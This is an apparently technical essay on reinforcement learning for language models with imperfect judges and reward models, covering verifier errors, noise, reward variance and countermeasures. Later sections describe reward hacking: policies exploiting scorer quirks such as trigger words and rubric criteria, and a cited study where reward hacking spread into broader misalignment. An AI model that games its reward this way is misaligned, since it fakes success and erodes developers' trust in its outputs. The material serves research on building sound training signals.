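*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 516 rollouts from 155 tasks that involved web research, files, databases and office programs. For the file, database and office tasks, it replayed the policy's actions to recreate the final state for the judge to inspect. The metric was F1, which combines precision with the share of real successes that the judge accepts. Tools raised F1 from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5 mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A stronger model can outscore a weaker one that has tools, as Gemini 3 Pro did when it scored 75.1 without them, above GPT-5 mini's 72.4.

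For DeepSeek-V3.2, most of the improvement came from accepting more of the real successes:

| Tasks | Failures accepted, no tools | Failures accepted, with tools | Successes rejected, no tools | Successes rejected, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-depth web research | 20.6% | 36.1% | 49.3% | 17.4% |
| Files | 49.8% | 49.3% | 30.5% | 8.6% |
| Databases | 69.8% | 56.6% | 11.4% | 6.4% |
| Presentations | 11.1% | 11.1% | 54.0% | 20.6% |
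| Spreadsheets | 33.3% | 19.3% | 28.1% | 21.1% |

Even with tools, the judge accepted about half of the failed rollouts on file tasks, and on web research it accepted more failures than it did without tools. A policy trained on these verdicts would often get a reward for failing. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

Shi and colleagues found that when the judge made a mistake, it had usually called the right tools. On file tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2, about 56% of the errors came from misreading what a tool returned, 37% from poor reasoning about correct evidence, and only 5% from failing to use a tool.

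In one task, the policy had to move every file with duplicate content to a separate folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge found all the duplicates and even wrote out the correct reading of the instruction, but then accepted the policy's version as defensible. In another task, the policy had to find a paper and rename it "answer.html". The judge found no file with that name and wrote that the policy had failed, yet the recorded verdict was a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of tokens or that the program reading its output picked up an earlier passage. During training, that pass would have been turned into a reward without any sign of a problem.

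More reasoning didn't reliably help either. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. In tests with DeepSeek-V3.2, allowing more interactions with the environment did raise scores, and the first few interactions raised them the most.

### Reading the record better

A reward model can also avoid some of the errors that a reward agent corrects if it reads the rollout more carefully. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built the Universal Verifier, which scores web tasks from the recorded actions and screenshots without interacting with the website. They report that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. It accepts between 1% and 8% of failed rollouts, compared with at least 22% for WebJudge and at least 45% for WebVoyager, two earlier judges.

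About half of the improvement in agreement came from better rubrics. The verifier writes the rubric from the task alone, before it sees the rollout, because a model that writes and applies a rubric in one step tends to fit the criteria to whatever the policy did. The criteria must not include requirements that the user never stated. They also must not overlap, because the rubric would then penalize one early mistake several times.

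For each criterion, the verifier then rates how relevant each screenshot is and examines the most relevant ones. It scores the rubric both with and without this evidence, which exposes claims the screenshots don't support. A separate pass looks for unwanted side effects, such as a warranty the policy added to an order, since a rubric can't list everything that might go wrong.

The Universal Verifier returns two scores. The process score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the policy went about the task, and the outcome score records whether the user got what they wanted. If the task is to message a landlord who only accepts messages through a website that requires a password the policy doesn't have, the policy can score 1 for process and still score 0 for outcome.

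Either the outcome score or the process score could serve as the reward. If the password page blocks every attempt at a task, a per-task baseline gives the outcome reward an advantage of zero, so the task neither helps nor harms the policy. If the page appears only sometimes, the outcome reward penalises good attempts that happen to be blocked, and the process score avoids that noise.

Rosset and colleagues refined the design over 32 experiments in three weeks, checking each version against human labels, so its agreement with people could be lower on unfamiliar kinds of tasks. They also gave the job to an AI research agent, which reached roughly 70% of the expert version's quality in about a day. The agent made mostly small, cautious changes and missed some of the main ideas, but it improved on the expert's best version when it started from there.

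Still, even a judge that reads the record perfectly can't tell a sent email from a draft if no screenshot shows the difference. The Universal Verifier's results suggest first improving how the judge reads the record, then using live checks for the remaining cases.

### Different scores for the same work

Sampled verdicts on the same output can vary widely. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, an analysis by the data company Scale AI, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave their production judge three identical copies of one output, and it scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175.

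With a baseline of 0.1, the advantages would be −0.1, 0.025 and 0.075, so training would discourage the output in one case and encourage it in the other two. Treating the three copies as a group in GRPO wouldn't solve this problem, because dividing by the standard deviation would turn pure noise into advantages of −1.36, 0.34 and 1.02.

Combining several verdicts reduces noise. The Universal Verifier can run its scoring steps several times and take the median process score and the majority outcome. A majority vote also makes VAGEN more accurate, but three verdicts take about 52 steps, nearly twice as many as the rollout.

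Voting doesn't help when every verdict has the same blind spot. Scale's judge gave a correct financial memo only 0.5 because the software that prepared the memo for it had dropped the charts. The judge still gave credit for the chart criteria, though it noted that it couldn't verify them. Once a vision model processed the charts, the score rose to 0.98. The judge then also caught a memo in which the policy had drawn a loss as a gain, and lowered its score to 0.35. Programs give identical files the same score, but Shi and colleagues at Scale found that programs have blind spots too.

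### Changing the evidence by inspecting it

A reward agent can also alter what it is judging. While looking for the tenant's email, it could open the draft and send it by accident. If it then judged the same rollout again, it would find the email in the sent folder. Restoring the computer from a saved copy before each verdict would prevent this, but Cui and colleagues describe that as slow and demanding on storage. Another option is to repeat the policy's actions on a fresh computer, but this doesn't always produce the same result. AJ-Bench relies on such replays, and it kept only the office tasks that ended in the same state every time.

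For repeated verdicts, VAGEN instead limits the verifier to read-only actions. The prompt tells it not to create files, change settings or buy anything, and a second language model checks its actions. Accuracy was only slightly lower without this restriction, so the verifier seldom destroys the evidence it needs. But a prompt instruction is weak protection for a real mailbox or bank account, and Cui and colleagues recommend an isolated environment with limited permissions. This is practical when training on simulated computers, but when the policy works on a live service, it is safest to give the reward agent an account that can't send, delete or buy anything.

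## How do scoring errors change the direction of the update?

Even a reward agent that inspects the result will accept some failed rollouts and reject some good ones. Training uses the score as a *proxy reward* in place of the *true reward*, which is the quality the designers want. The damage from errors in the proxy depends more on which rollouts they favour than on their average size.

The scorer's error has two parts. Let $e(x,y)$ be the average error if the scorer judged the same rollout many times, and let $\xi$ be the part that changes from one judgment to the next and averages zero. The score is then $R(x,y)+e(x,y)+\xi$, and the expected update is

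$$\nabla_\theta J+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[e(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

The random part $\xi$ averages out and only adds noise to the update, but the systematic part remains in the second term. By the same derivation that gave the policy gradient, this term is the gradient of the average scoring error over the policy's rollouts, so it moves the policy towards rollouts that the scorer overrates. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves for REINFORCE that averaging over more rollouts reduces the variance of the update but doesn't remove this bias.

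### One overrated email

Suppose a policy writes emails A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The scorer makes a mistake only on A. The last column of the table gives the rate at which a small step raises true reward, compared with the rate under correct scores. The rate is the dot product of the expected update and the true gradient.

| Scores for A, B and C | Expected logit update | Rise in true reward |
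|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 (correct) | (−0.13, 0.042, 0.088) | 100% |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.9 | (−0.005, −0.033, 0.038) | 10% |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 | (0.02, −0.048, 0.028) | −8% |
| 1.0, 0.6, 0.9 | (0.07, −0.078, 0.008) | −44% |
| 0.0, 0.6, 0.9 | (−0.18, 0.072, 0.108) | 136% |
| 0.7, 1.1, 1.4 (all 0.5 too high) | (−0.13, 0.042, 0.088) | 100% |

When A gets a score of 0.7, true reward rises only about a tenth as fast as it would with correct scores. The error also pushes B down, even though B's own score is correct, because it raises the policy's average score to 0.71, which is above B's score. When A gets 1.0, true reward falls. If training continues, the policy ends up writing only A, and its true reward drops from 0.46 to 0.2.

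Scoring A at 0.7 or at 0.8 produces the same ranking, with C first and B last, but true reward rises with one score and at first falls with the other. A benchmark that only checks rankings would rate these two scorers equally. Adding 0.5 to every score is a large error by most measures, but it changes nothing because it acts like a constant baseline. Scoring A too low speeds up learning.

### Random errors

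Suppose instead that the scorer is right on average, but each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The expected update is still correct, but with the value as the baseline, the variance of the update rises from about 0.03 to 0.085, so an equally precise estimate takes almost three times as many rollouts.

For rewards of 0 or 1, a random error means that the scorer sometimes flips the reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that the average score is then

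$$(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,R+\rho_0,$$

where $\rho_0$ is the chance of accepting a wrong answer and $\rho_1$ the chance of rejecting a right one. With rates of 20% and 10%, the average score is $0.7R+0.2$. The constant has no effect, so the expected update keeps its direction and shrinks to 70% of its length. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for group methods. As long as the scorer accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, random flips change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

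That conclusion is weaker when training uses a KL penalty. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) points out that random flips shrink the reward signal while the penalty stays the same, so the final policy is worse too. In the example, this is equivalent to making the penalty 43% stronger.

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. One subtracts $\rho_0$ from the reward and divides by $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$, which restores the correct reward on average. The other needs only $\rho_1$ and replaces rewards of 1 and 0 with weights of $\rho_1$ and $\rho_1-1$, or 0.1 and −0.9 in the example. In plain REINFORCE, this is the same as subtracting a constant baseline of 0.9 from the reward. Neither correction therefore changes the average direction of the update, which was already correct despite the random flips. Both improved results in GRPO experiments, where Cai and colleagues passed the corrected weights directly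 to the policy objective. Some of that gain may come from larger updates or a better baseline.

Experiments mostly confirm that training still works with a fair amount of random error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on short Python problems and inverted all the test results of a group of rollouts with a certain probability. With correct scoring, the model averaged 0.890 on new problems. Error rates of up to 20% lowered this score by less than 1 point, a rate of 30% lowered it by about 2 points, and a rate of 40% lowered it substantially. Results varied between training runs, however, so the true effect at 20% could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

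*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes that this says much about real scorers, because a program's errors aren't random. If it misreads an answer once, it will misread the same answer every time. But permanent errors aren't always destructive either. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some of the correct answers in the training data with the wrong answer that the model itself gave most often. With up to 30% of the answers replaced, test results in most settings stayed close to those from training on correct data.

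A likely reason is that a wrong answer to one problem is useless for the next, so the errors don't reward any general habit. Many real scoring errors do reward one. For example, Cai and colleagues cite findings that judge models accepted 35% to 67% of wrong answers that began with a phrase about solving the problem step by step. When errors depend on an answer's content in this way, Cai and colleagues' corrections remove only the average effect.

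### Errors with a pattern

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors that a policy can learn to trigger or avoid. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the true reward. With correct scoring, the share of right answers rose from about 20% to 90%. They then added one kind of error at a time:

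| Error in the scorer | Result |
|---|---|
| Moderate random flips | Slower, but a similar final level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower, but a similar final level |
| Rejects every answer written in English | Much slower at first, then improves |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
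| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

Wrongly rejecting answers did less harm than wrongly accepting them. When the scorer rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then got better at arithmetic. But when the scorer accepted answers that were close but wrong, almost every rollout earned a reward by about step 50, which left the policy nothing to learn from.

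The two trigger words had different effects because of the text that came with them. A policy that began with "Certainly" still did the calculation, but one that wrote "python" produced something like a program and then made up its output, giving −33.054 for the sum above instead of 79.637. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*, the average true advantage of the rollouts that contain a pattern. In tests with many three-word phrases, common phrases led to collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared before they could do harm.

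The same happens with the three emails. B is better than the policy's average, so if the scorer gives B a score of 1.0, true reward rises from 0.46 at first but ends up at 0.6 because the policy eventually writes only B. A is worse than average, so overrating A makes the policy worse than at the start.

The overall error rate did not predict these results. In one test, the scorer accepted wrong answers within a set distance above or below the correct number. Egashira and colleagues changed it to accept errors on only one side, which halved the range of accepted errors but led to worse policies, especially with OLMo. They suggest the one-sided errors pushed the policy towards always guessing too high or always guessing too low.

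Scoring with the correct program in one step out of ten mostly prevented the plateaus but only slightly delayed the collapse. Preventing the collapse required correct scoring in every second step.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced their unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy scored 0.487 before training. Training with the weaker judge, which had 4 billion parameters, still raised its best score to 0.704. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.900 with real tests. These are single runs, and the judges differed in both the number and the kind of errors they made.

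### When the scores barely differ

A scorer can also rank every answer correctly and still train the policy slowly. If A, B and C get 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57, they are in the right order, but the gaps between them are a tenth of their proper size. The update is therefore a tenth of the size it should be, and true reward rises no faster than with the scorer that gave A 0.7.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this effect in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* through the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores that a policy's answers to one task receive. This is different from the noise in the update. When reward variance is low, the policy's typical answers all get nearly the same score, so small changes to the policy hardly affect its average score and the objective is almost flat.

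Multiplying all the scores by ten would fix the example above, so Razin and colleagues compare reward models on a common scale. The problem remains if a scorer uses most of its range on answers the policy almost never writes. For example, a judge that easily separates gibberish from fluent text may give 0.90 to every email from a competent policy.

They prove three results:

1. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the reward variance at the start, averaged over the training tasks. Making $v$ 1,000 times smaller raises this minimum tenfold.
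2. A reward model with a perfect ranking can be arbitrarily slow, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast. The inaccurate model only has to give one good answer a much higher score than everything else.
3. The best reward model for one policy can be a poor choice for another, because the two policies write different answers.

All three results assume exact gradients and extremely small steps. The first holds for any model that generates text token by token. The other two also assume that every possible answer has its own parameter, so learning about one email doesn't affect similar ones.

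Razin and colleagues then tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, played the part of the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, using different shares of answers from the policy itself, and built a sixth by compressing the true scores without changing their order. The table shows four of these reward models and the true reward:

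| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on the policy's answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed scorer raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate scorers did. In the first two passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models even raised true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

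The negative correlation is partly due to the design, because the comparison covers only a few scorers, including one built to be both accurate and slow. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on. With the imperfect reward models, true reward levelled off sooner and could later fall. High reward variance speeds up learning, but the learning goes in the right direction only if the reward model is accurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training on the one with the highest reward variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate, so true reward did not rise accordingly.

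### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts individual scoring errors by their effect on training. In most cases, the effect depends on the policy's average score and the probability that it writes the misscored answer.

| Error | Effect on true reward |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because training can end at the bad answer |
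| A bad but likely answer gets a middling score, above the policy's average | Harmful, because training can stall there |
| An answer gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Usually benign, unless it is the best answer |
| An answer that the policy almost never writes gets a wrong score | Benign |
| A mediocre answer, more likely than the best one, gets a low score | Can be beneficial |

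The result for the rare answer holds only for a limited training time, because the proof requires the answer to be exponentially rarer for longer runs. It therefore gives little reassurance about a long run in which the policy gradually discovers a high-scoring mistake.

A policy can get stuck on mediocre answers because the expected update multiplies each answer's advantage by its probability. Suppose the policy writes emails A, B and C with probabilities of 0.39, 0.60 and 0.01. Its expected score is 0.447, so C has an advantage of 0.453, about three times B's 0.153. But B is 60 times as likely as C, so B's logit rises by 0.092 and C's by only 0.0045. After the softmax, C's probability falls, even though C is the best email and the scores are correct.

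As training continues, the policy writes B almost every time. B's advantage is then close to zero, C hardly ever appears, and the policy barely changes. If the scorer had wrongly given B a score of 0.2, the same as A, only C would have had a positive advantage, and its probability would have risen from the first step.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by a mediocre answer grows without limit as the best answer becomes rarer. If $p$ is the initial probability of the best answer, training takes time at least of order $p^{-14/13}$ when the mediocre answer gets its true score, and at most of order $p^{-1}$ when it gets a low one. The guaranteed ratio between the two times therefore grows only as the thirteenth root of $1/p$. Their simulations show clear delays, so this bound may understate the actual slowdown.

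The theory makes three simplifications. It covers only one task, uses exact gradients instead of samples, and treats the policy as a linear softmax, in which each answer has a fixed list of features and its logit is a weighted sum of them. The theorem about mediocre answers also assumes that the answers share no features. When a mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning to write it can help the policy reach the best one, and the trap may disappear. For example, learning to write a polite email without a date probably helps the policy learn to write a polite email with one.

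### Why partial credit can hurt

Partial credit gives mediocre answers a middling score on purpose. Shang and colleagues tested partial credit by adding two requirements to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, giving either 0.5 for each requirement the response met or 1 only if it met both.

When the policy initially met one requirement much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it met the two about equally often at first, both rewards tended to work well.

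All-or-nothing rewards aren't always better. A policy that almost never meets both requirements almost never gets a reward, and Shang and colleagues cite work in which starting with partial credit and switching to all-or-nothing rewards later did better. In some of their own tests, the policy learned both requirements quickly with partial credit, while the all-or-nothing reward failed. Weighted rubrics also give partial credit, so they too can reinforce a bad answer. The rubric for the sodium bicarbonate question gives the answer with the dangerous dose a score of 0.38, and if the policy's average score is 0.2, training will reinforce that answer.

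### Predicting which reward model will work

Ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang and colleagues propose a *harm-aware accuracy* that ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answer scores below the policy's average. Suppose that average is 0.46, and a scorer gives a good email 0.25 and a bad one 0.30. The ranking is wrong, but it doesn't count as a mistake because both scores are below the average, so training won't make either email more likely. It would count if the bad email got 0.70, because training would then make that email more likely. The developer has to sample some answers from the policy to estimate the average, which takes little compute compared with training.

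To test the measure, they trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models. They again used ArmoRM as the true reward and averaged three runs for each combination. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible gain. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving less weight to answers the policy was unlikely to write did not consistently help, although the theory suggests it should.

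Accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training data predicted the results much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2. A developer choosing between reward models will learn more from a short training run with each than from any of these measures.

### With one rollout per task

The error term is an average over the policy's rollouts, so it is the same whether a batch holds 64 tasks with eight rollouts each or 512 tasks with one. Apart from effects such as GRPO's division by the standard deviation, single-rollout training does not change systematic error, but it does make errors harder to notice. Someone comparing eight emails to the same landlord can see that the longest ones always score highest, or that the scorer gives all of them 0.90. With one email, a score far above the baseline could reflect a real improvement or a scoring mistake.

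Random errors may affect the two approaches differently. Plesner and colleagues compared four kinds of random error, all at a rate of 10%. The table gives the best score on new problems:

| Test results that are inverted | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for a whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for single rollouts | 0.864 | 0.866 |
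| Single results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors in single rollouts or single results did more harm than errors shared by a whole group, though most of these figures come from only one or two runs. GRPO's normalisation is a possible cause. If all eight rollouts fail and the scorer accepts one by mistake, that rollout gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38, when all eight should get zero. *MC-GRPO* (2026) finds that the group mean is most vulnerable to outliers and noisy rewards when the group has only two rollouts, and uses the median instead.

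In single-rollout training, one wrong score hardly moves the stored baseline, so the error doesn't spread to other rollouts of the task. If the baseline is close to zero, the wrongly accepted rollout still gets an advantage of about 1 before any scaling over the batch. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation enlarges small score differences on a particular task, but scaling over the batch can't, so low reward variance could be a greater problem with single rollouts.

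There appears to be no published experiment on noisy rewards with strictly one rollout per task. The closest is Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *VRPO*, who compared group methods with PPO and REINFORCE++, neither of which needs a group. In one experiment, the reward was agreement with the majority of five answers from the original model, which was often wrong. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics, science and factual questions:

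| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.4% | 34.6% |
| GRPO | 14.4% | 35.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 23.7% | 36.6% |
| REINFORCE++ | 18.6% | 36.6% |
| PPO | 20.6% | 34.6% |
| VRPO | 25.1% | 38.1% |

Neither approach is clearly better. GRPO did worst on the weaker model. Dr. GRPO, which also uses groups but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, did better than both PPO and REINFORCE++, so the division may matter more than the use of groups.

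Zhu and colleagues also trained a policy for customer-service conversations with a learned reward model. With GRPO and PPO, replies kept getting longer, and final performance fell to 36.2% with GRPO and 40.1% with PPO. VRPO, their version of PPO, limits how much information the value model can take from the text and trains it to focus on important words. With VRPO, reply length stayed stable and final performance was 83.8%.

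A good value model can correct a noisy reward, as they conclude, but only when $\lambda$ is below 1 in generalised advantage estimation, where its predictions supply part of the credit. It can't do so when used purely as a baseline. For example, a value model that ignores length would dilute a bonus for long replies, while an ordinary one would learn to predict the bonus.

Developers can recover some of the missing comparisons before training starts. Single-stream Policy Optimization already makes eight initial attempts at each task to set its baselines. Developers can use these attempts to find tasks whose scores barely vary and to check whether longer answers to the same task score higher. If people or a stronger judge check a sample of the attempts, developers can also see whether the features the scorer favours are more common in good answers or bad ones. But these checks describe only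 the initial policy, and Egashira and colleagues found that the rate of wrongly accepted answers can start very low and still climb to nearly 100%.

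## What happens when the policy learns to exploit its scorer?

A scoring error that is rare at the start of training can become common. Updates favour rollouts that the scorer overrates, so the policy produces more of them, and later updates reinforce the pattern. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a policy raises the proxy reward in ways that don't raise the true reward. This doesn't require any intention to cheat, because a given score moves the parameters by the same amount whether or not the rollout deserved it.

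Such a habit can go almost unnoticed for a long time. Suppose the scorer adds a small bonus to every email that ends with a confident summary, and the policy writes such an ending 1% of the time. If one logit controls the ending and $q$ is its current probability, the expected update to the logit is proportional to $q(1-q)$, which is tiny while the ending is rare. With a small, constant step size, the rise from 1% to 2% takes almost as long as the rise from 2% to 50%.

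To detect this exploitation, developers need a second judge. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same responses with the judge used in training and with a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, the paper counts that as hacking, because a fixed bias in either judge would only shift its curve up or down. That holds for a bias that adds the same amount to every score, but if the stronger judge penalizes long answers, its scores will also fall as the answers grow, even if nothing else about them gets worse.

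### When more proxy reward means less true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far training can go before the policy exploits its scorer. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy with PPO on a proxy model's scores and scored its responses with the gold model.

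The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. The gold score, set to zero for the initial policy, followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$. With made-up values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when $d$ is 4.5 and is back to zero when $d$ is 12.2. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.3 moves the peak out to a distance of 10.3 and raises it to 3.1.

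Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$ but about the same $\alpha$, so the policy could improve for longer before its gold score fell. Training the proxy models on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but its score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller policy's.

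For the true reward to fall, the reward model's errors have to get worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise alone doesn't explain the fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, responses with higher proxy scores are still better on average, only by less than their scores suggest. When the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of the apparent gain is real.

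These experiments used GPT-3 models, and Gao and colleagues didn't expect them to show what happens when a policy actively manipulates its scorer. The gold model also can't reveal mistakes in human judgment. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. It also cites evidence of the same rise and fall in direct preference optimization, which doesn't use a separate reward model.

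### Generative judges and rubrics

A judge that checks answers against a rubric seems harder to exploit than a reward model that outputs a single score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested this in four training runs, two with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and two with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

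Every 25 steps, the study looked at the criteria that the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. The last column shows how many of these newly accepted criteria all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
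| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine.

A rising share of undeserved credit doesn't prove that the policy got worse, because the share could also rise when the policy runs out of real improvements. HealthBench, the separate medical benchmark, gives better evidence. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The score of the policy trained with the strong judge was still rising at the last check, at 0.316.

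The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited points that the answer never made, or treated a mention of the right topic as the specific claim that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, but in nearly the same proportions.

A policy can also exploit the rubric itself, even if the judge applies it correctly. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original policy's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale without the rubric, training changed the ratings as follows:

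| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

A rubric that mostly rewards the presence of content would be expected to produce this result. The share of content criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share they met of criteria about avoiding mistakes fell slightly. Compared with the weak judge, the strong judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and reduced it even more in science, but did not prevent it. All four runs used GRPO, with one run per setting. The panel consists of language models, which may share some of the training judge's preferences.

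Two newer methods change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of it at every step, so that the policy can't keep optimising the same criteria. This could work poorly with stored baselines, because a rollout's reward would depend partly on which criteria remained at that step. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs weak criteria before training starts.

No comparable experiment seems to have tracked proxy and true reward through a long run with a reward agent. VAGEN's training run raised success on an independent test, but that is weak evidence about the effects of much longer training. A reward agent can catch false reports, but it also gives the policy a new way to influence the score, by changing the files and settings that the agent will inspect.

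### Misbehaviour outside the task

Reward hacking may also affect how a policy behaves outside the task it hacks, so hacking a coding test is a problem even for a developer who doesn't care about that test. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of defences against reward hacking, cites a November 2025 Anthropic study. In that study, a large model that learned to hack its rewards also became *emergently misaligned*, meaning it misbehaved in ways that the training had not targeted.

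Anthropic reduced this spread by penalising hacks that an accurate monitor had detected. It also succeeded with *inoculation prompting*, which tells the policy during training that the hack is acceptable in this setting. This is meant to keep the policy from learning to behave this way in general, and developers remove the instruction when they use the model. *Steering RL Training* found that inoculation gave only modest protection against the hacking itself, with large differences between runs. It didn't test whether the prompts limit wider misbehaviour, so the two results are compatible.

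### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

The KL penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text that the scorer rates most reliably. The main extra work is computing the reference policy's probabilities for each rollout. The penalty also limits useful changes to the policy along with harmful ones.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the initial policy, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

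Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, found that raising the penalty's strength from 0.01 to 0.1 led to better responses and lower proxy scores. This is consistent with the earlier result, because they compared policies after the same amount of training, when the policy with the weak penalty had moved further from its starting point. A developer who can recognise the best checkpoint could stop training there. The penalty is more useful when no trusted measurement identifies that checkpoint, but its strength is then also hard to choose.

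### Bounded rewards

The scores of a scalar reward model have no upper limit, so the policy can keep earning more by moving further into the range where they are least reliable. Fu and colleagues limit this with Preference As Reward (PAR). It compares the policy's response $y$ with $M$ reference responses to the same task:

$$r_{\text{PAR}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

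Each term is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person would prefer the policy's response to that reference. A response that scores the same as the reference gets 0.5, and leads of 2, 4 and 6 points get 0.88, 0.982 and 0.998. Increasing the lead from 0 to 2 points therefore adds 0.38, while increasing it from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02.

PAR also removes the reward model's arbitrary offset for each task by subtracting the reference score. One reference response per task worked about as well as ten. The reference responses don't have to change during training, so a developer can generate and score one per task in advance, which makes PAR well suited to single rollouts.

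Fu and colleagues trained the small language model Gemma2-2B with PPO, which needs no groups, and a reward model that ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained policies with the policy from before reinforcement learning. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, adjusted for response length:

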